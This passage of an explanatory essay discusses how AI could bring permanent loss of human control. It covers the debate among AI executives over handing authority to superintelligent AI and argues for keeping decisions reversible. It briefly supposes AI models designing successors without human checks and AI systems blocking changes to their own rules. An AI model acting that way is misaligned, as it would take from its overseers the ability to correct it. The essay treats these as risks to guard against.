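People have predicted permanent rule before. The Nazis' "thousand-year Reich" lasted twelve years. In 1979 the American political scientist Jeane Kirkpatrick wrote that the history of the century gave no grounds for expecting radical totalitarian regimes to transform themselves. Ten years later, communist governments were falling across eastern Europe, several with little violence. Those regimes all needed human soldiers and officials, so their failures don't refute the argument that a regime that didn't need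 them could last. But Kirkpatrick also had good reasons for her view, including the evidence at the time. Her mistake is a reason to be less confident about the new argument, which has no historical cases to support it.

### Handing decisions to AI

People could also lose control permanently by giving it away. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. They reason that once AI is demonstrably better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters, people would die if it weren't allowed to decide. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that people would want to turn over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that nobody should be okay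 with a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also defended human control.

Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks. None of these executives was neutral, since all three companies sell AI that automates work and Anthropic had listed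 its shares only the week before.

When people delegate something to AI, whether they can reverse the decision matters more for the long-term future than whether they have delegated part of government or a task. A parliament that let an AI system set interest rates for five years would be delegating part of government, but it could then end the arrangement. Designing the next AI model is a task, but if each model designed its successor without human checks, people might never regain control of the models' goals. Amodei seems to recognise this, since he wants meaningful human supervision of AI that helps to build more powerful AI.

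People can take a job back from AI only while they keep the authority and skill to do it, and both can disappear gradually. A hospital that lets AI read its scans can easily go back to human readers while its radiologists still work there, but less easily thirty years after it stopped training new ones. Kulveit and colleagues warn that many such changes together could make the loss of human influence "effectively irreversible".

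An employee of a large AI lab told the writer Ruxandra Teslo that he saw no other option than permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI (Teslo, *Handing over humanity*, 2026). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this attitude the "silent consensus". He said in a lecture that people share it because they think a handover to AI is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

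Ball rejects it, partly because its supporters would have expected today's AI to put far more people out of work than it has. That is fair evidence that they overestimated the speed of change, but weak evidence about the eventual outcome. He admits he could be wrong if AI-run companies start to beat those run by people. Competition would then favour handing decisions to AI, much as Dafoe's theory predicts.

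### Preserving the ability to change course

Long-run lock-in could be highly contingent, because it might depend on who happened to be ahead when AI became powerful enough to make it possible. Once it happened, though, people could change very little. Someone who isn't sure what the best future looks like can therefore aim to leave that choice to later generations.

Suppose people must choose between two constitutions for the world, one worth 100 units and the other worth nothing. If they choose permanently now, they have a 60 per cent chance of picking the better one, so the choice is worth 60 units on average. If waiting would raise that chance to 90 per cent, waiting is worth 90 units. But somebody might impose the worthless constitution in the meantime. Waiting is still better unless the chance of this is more than one in three.

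This could mean giving treaties expiry dates, keeping people trained to do important work, and making sure AI systems can't block changes to their own rules. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* applies the idea to the resources of space, which a country or company with a temporary lead might otherwise claim permanently. Delaying such claims would let more people influence how the resources are shared.

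One objection to keeping the future open is that some things should be hard to reverse. Few people want each generation to reconsider whether to allow slavery. A society that can change anything can also vote to abolish elections, so the institutions that let it change course need some protection. Germany's 1949 constitution, written after the Nazis had used legal powers to destroy a democracy, forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity.

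It makes sense to protect procedures such as elections and free debate more strongly than particular policies, because they let people correct mistakes. But the line between procedures and policies isn't always clear, and MacAskill warns that even an agreement on minimal moral rules could grow into a much more complete lock-in. The people who write the rules may also protect the wrong thing. The framers of the American constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. Because that protection had an expiry date, Congress was able to ban the trade, and did so from the first day it could.
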